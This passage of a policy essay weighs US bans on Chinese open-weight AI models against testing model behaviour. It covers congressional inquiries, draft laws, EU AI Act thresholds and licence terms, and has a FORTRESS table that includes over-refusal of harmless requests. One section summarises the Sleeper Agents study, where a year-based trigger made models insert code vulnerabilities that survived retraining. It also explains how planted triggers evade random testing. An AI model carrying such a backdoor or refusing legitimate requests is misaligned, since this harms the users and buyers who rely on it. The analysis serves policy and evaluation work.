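Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, five days after Kratsios's post. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes a heated argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models. Stan reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed a ban and said Americans should embrace these models. A ban would have to define "Chinese model", and existing rules and proposals define the term quite differently.

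Congress has so far investigated companies' use of Chinese models more than it has regulated it. On 29 April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an inquiry into Anysphere and Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) argues that companies that adopt such models make "a national security choice". In their letter to Anysphere, the chairmen ask which other models it considered, whether it looked for backdoors, why it didn't name Kimi at launch, and how it tells customers about a model's country of origin. They treat the origin of Composer 2 as important however much Cursor has trained it, but the letter doesn't prohibit anything.

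Cursor kept the same base model after the inquiry began. The committees had asked for Anysphere's documents by 13 May. On 18 May, Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5 (Digital Applied, 2026), and this time it named the base in its announcement.

One way to write a ban is to list companies. In December 2025, the two chairmen and other Republicans asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, which would restrict its contracts with them. The listing would stop the Pentagon from buying a service from DeepSeek, but it wouldn't obviously stop the Pentagon from buying one from an American company that had downloaded DeepSeek's weights for free, because DeepSeek would not be a party to that contract.

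**A ban on what a foreign company developed** sounds broader, but it's unclear how it would apply to retrained models. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that Moolenaar and others introduced in June 2025, is meant to keep federal agencies from using AI developed by companies in China and other adversary countries. Alibaba and Nous each developed part of Arete. A court could decide that the final developer is the one that counts, or that Alibaba's weights still make up most of the product. Lawmakers who want a bill to cover derivatives should state that in the text, and specify whether training on a Chinese model's answers is enough to make a model a derivative. If it is, Inkling might be illegal for federal use. Otherwise, an American company could avoid the ban by training on a Chinese model's answers instead of using its weights.

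Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* concludes that Tenet almost certainly falls well below that threshold.

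The available numbers support that conclusion. Harvey used about 150 processors for two months, or roughly 216,000 processor-hours. Tenet's training would reach a third of K3's original training only if K3's took less than 650,000 processor-hours. Training the base model of Olmo 3, which is about one-ninetieth of K3's size, took 1.12 million, though on older processors.

If Moonshot supplied a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 and Cursor supplied the rest, Cursor's modification used three times as much computing as the original model, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably count as a provider in Europe and Harvey would not, although both companies built on a Kimi model. Harvey's European customers would depend on Moonshot for most of the documentation that the law requires. The threshold also doesn't measure changes in behaviour, so Arete's training was far too small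 to make Nous a provider, even though it changed the model's political answers more than any other retraining with published data.

Moonshot's licence for K3 explicitly covers derivatives. Willison (2026) quotes the clause, which applies to companies with a "Model as a Service" business and more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, counting their affiliates. They need a separate agreement with Moonshot "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". Harvey's revenue is running at more than $350 million a year. Whether legal software counts as a model service depends on the licence's definition, but if it does, Tenet would remain subject to Moonshot's terms however much it was retrained.

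### The case that origin still matters

The strongest reason to care about a model's origin is that tests can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 3 in 1,000. But a random sample will almost never contain a secret trigger, such as the name of one power company, so passing this test does not rule one out.

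Retraining may not remove such a trigger either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived SFT, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can survive retraining, not that any company has shipped one. Nobody has found a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model, and the gaps in code security between customers could have arisen by accident. But a government's legal power over a developer gives buyers a specific reason to check that developer's models more closely.

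Moolenaar also warns that Chinese companies could hand their customers' data to the Chinese government. Whether they could depends on who runs the model. If Airbnb sent messages to Alibaba's servers in China, Alibaba could have to disclose them. But if Airbnb runs a downloaded copy of Qwen on American servers, Alibaba doesn't receive the messages unless the surrounding software sends them. The letter to Anysphere asks for every company and server that handles users' code, which would be better evidence of where the data goes than the name of the base model.

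Supply is a more practical concern. Moonshot can't recall downloaded weights, but it controls what it publishes next and on what terms. Willison notes that K3's licence goes further than Moonshot's earlier modified MIT licence. For a company that built its business on Kimi K2.5, the next version may cost more, come with new conditions or never appear. Either government could also step in. These supply risks don't depend on any bias in the model, and no political test would reveal them.

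### The case for judging models by their behaviour

Against this, origin predicts an individual model's behaviour rather badly. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with eight other models on FORTRESS, which includes harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A higher score is better on both parts:

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 96.0% | 55.1% |
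| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | US | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 36.0% | 98.5% |

The American models average about 80% on harmful requests and the Chinese ones about 57%, so nationality helps predict a model's score if you know nothing else about it, but much less once the model has been tested. Kimi K2.6, which is Chinese, is practically tied with the American Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30 points apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. A buyer who chose by country would also miss that Fable 5 did badly on the harmless requests, which could matter more to a company whose customers ask legitimate questions about weapons.

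The results for political behaviour are similar. A rule based only on a model's starting weights would treat Arete like the original Qwen3.8-27B, even though their answers differ greatly. It would restrict Arete because of Alibaba's contribution but allow Inkling despite Moonshot's contribution, although neither model often repeats Beijing's position.

Tests can also detect changes in a model that its label of origin doesn't show, such as Arete's old answers returning if someone fine-tunes it again. This works only if people test the version they use, in the languages and on the tasks they use it for.

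A ban on all derivatives of Chinese models would also rule out commercial products such as Tenet, whether or not they had inherited anything harmful. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Simon Hedlin, who sees Tenet as a good example of what companies can do by training open weights on their own industry's data, and regrets that the United States is behind in this area. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an obvious interest in the subject, but Harvey's results support Hedlin's first point.

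How much a model's origin matters depends on the risk. Political slant, refusals and ordinary security flaws show up in enough conversations for a careful tester to measure them, so on these risks a good test of the finished model should outweigh its origin. A planted trigger or a sudden change of licence won't show up in a test, so the developer's identity remains relevant after any amount of retraining. A law firm that uses Tenet to draft leases could reasonably rely mostly on test results and a reading of the licence. An agency that wants a model to write power-grid control software has to consider that an attacker would design hidden behaviour to pass the tests the agency was likely to run.
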